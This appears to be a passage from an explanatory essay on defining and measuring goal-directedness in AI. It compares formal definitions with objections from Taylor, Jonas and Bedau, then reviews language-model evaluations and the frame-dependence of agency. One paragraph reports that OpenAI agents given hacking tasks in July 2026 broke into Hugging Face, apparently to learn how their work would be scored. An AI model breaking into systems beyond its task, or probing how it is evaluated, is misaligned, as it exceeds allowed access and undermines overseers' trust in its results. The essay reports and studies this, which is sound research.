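The choice of baseline causes more trouble. Suppose someone releases a marble on either side of a bowl and treats the direction it rolls as its choice. The marble always rolls toward the bottom, so measured against chance it scores a full bit, the same as a perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues avoid this result by comparing the goal with the best mechanical description of the system, which for a marble is very good.

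MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. They present this as a desirable property, and for most purposes it is, since such a system is not steering toward the goal. But an alchemist seeking the philosopher's stone also scores zero for that goal, because the stone does not exist and nothing he does affects whether he obtains it.

### The old objections, one definition at a time

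| Objection | Raised by | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any result can count as the goal | Taylor, 1950 | Answered | Answered | Answered only if the observer excludes the system's own actions |
| The goal may not exist | Taylor, 1950 | Answered if the agent may have false beliefs | Answered | Not answered |
| A relay can do a pilot's work without his purposes | Jonas, 1953 | Not answered | Answered for fixed relays, not for ones that learn | Not answered |
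| The behavior fits several goals | Scheffler, 1959 | Divides the probability among them | Answered for anything the experimenter can vary | Favors the best fit, even if it is too narrow |
| Marbles and pendulums qualify | Bedau, 1992 | Answered | Answered | Not answered |
| A goal requires something of value | Bedau, 1992 | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |

Kenton and colleagues can accommodate the alchemist because their test depends on what a system would do if the world were different. He would have heated lead if that had produced the philosopher's stone. The test also separates two of Taylor's three drivers, the one who wants to hit a pedestrian and the one who only wants to frighten him. If they learn that the man is deaf and has his back turned, the second driver has no reason to carry on. But like other accounts based on what a system would do, this one fails when the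 change alters the goal itself. For example, the first driver may feel ashamed when he hears that the man is deaf, and go home.

No definition in the table requires a goal to be good for anything. All three represent goals with a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to outcomes the system favors, and a system can favor what harms it. Bedau would call this an omission, but a rat that presses a lever for cocaine until it starves is a problem for his own account. If someone moved the drug to another lever, the rat would learn to press that one, so the drug seems to be its goal even though it harms the rat.

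### Testing language models

A low score can mean that a system does not care about a goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result).

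If random building gives towers of 15 centimeters and a model's abilities should give 17, a model that builds 16.5 scores 0.75, because it gains 1.5 of the 2 centimeters its abilities should add. A model that does its best and fails can still score 1, and so could the patient in the 1943 paper who spills his water, however his hand moves.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters tall. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, with errors of about 10 percent. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated a single block's height when that was its only job. They then simulated thousands of builders with the same accuracy to find out how tall the towers should be. In harder tasks, the model had to build two towers as equal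 in height as possible. In some of these, the models had to stack the blocks themselves, while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, and telling it that its answer did not matter made its performance worse.

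The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task. Except for the Gemini models, this order also broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores now matter less than the method.

The method also has the weakness that Powers found in studies of pilots and gunners, because it scores subjects against a goal the experimenter chose. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the goal stated in the prompt. But developers may have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, and a model pursuing those goals would take few measurements. It would then seem weakly committed to the tower task, even though it was fully committed to saving time.

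Investigators of real incidents face the same ambiguity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents given hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They might have been looking for the answers or for information about how their work would be scored. The evaluation organization METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

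*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones while the researchers vary the task. The agent coped well when they transformed the environment without making it harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected it. The researchers also trained probes, simple programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity, to find out whether the agent held information about its goal before and after it reasoned. Such probes could help with cases that behavior alone can't settle, but a successful probe would show only that the information is present. Showing that the agent uses it would take a further experiment.

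### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these methods require somebody to choose a list of goals, a set of variables or a baseline. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a choice is unavoidable. It defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. It holds that each condition depends on a prior commitment by the observer. These commitments make up a "reference frame", and the paper regards the choice of frame as arbitrary.

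The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that when a person explores with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues had already conceded that if a model leaves out a system's real goal, their procedure may label the last step before it as the goal. For example, if a model of a naval attack omits the sinking of the ship, the procedure may label contact with the ship as the goal.

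Goals are the hardest case, because any behavior can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to want to convince everyone that it is a rock. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell discussed a mathematical version of this problem in 2000, in work on inferring goals from behavior. A goal that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with any behavior, because no action serves it better than any other. An observer therefore needs some additional principle for choosing among goals, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that predict well.

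This argument shows that a verdict about agency is incomplete until we state our assumptions, but not that those assumptions are arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive power, which is Dennett's standard. Some of the dependence on frames is also harmless. "The torpedo is not an agent" and "the torpedo with its engineers is an agent" can both be true because they are claims about different systems. Turning the dial to 25 will distinguish the broken thermostat from a working one, whichever frame we prefer. In physics, speed depends on the frame, but a formula converts speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such formula yet, because they leave an exact definition of an agent's frame to later work.

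Whether a system counts as adaptive can depend on how one describes it. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question is what it adapts to. Suppose a user tells an AI system built on a language model that two buttons have swapped functions, and the system starts pressing the other one. Its weights have not changed, so one can say that a fixed rule has received new information, like a torpedo whose target has turned. One can also say that the system has learned that its actions have different effects and has changed its policy, which would make it an agent by the definition that excludes the torpedo.

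Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because we usually change what we do when someone tells us that our actions have new consequences. If telling a person counts, it is hard to see why telling the model should not. Taylor suspected that observers bring their own purposes into their descriptions of machines. Under this definition, they bring in only a boundary between a system's rule and its information, but whether the system counts as an agent depends on where they draw that boundary.
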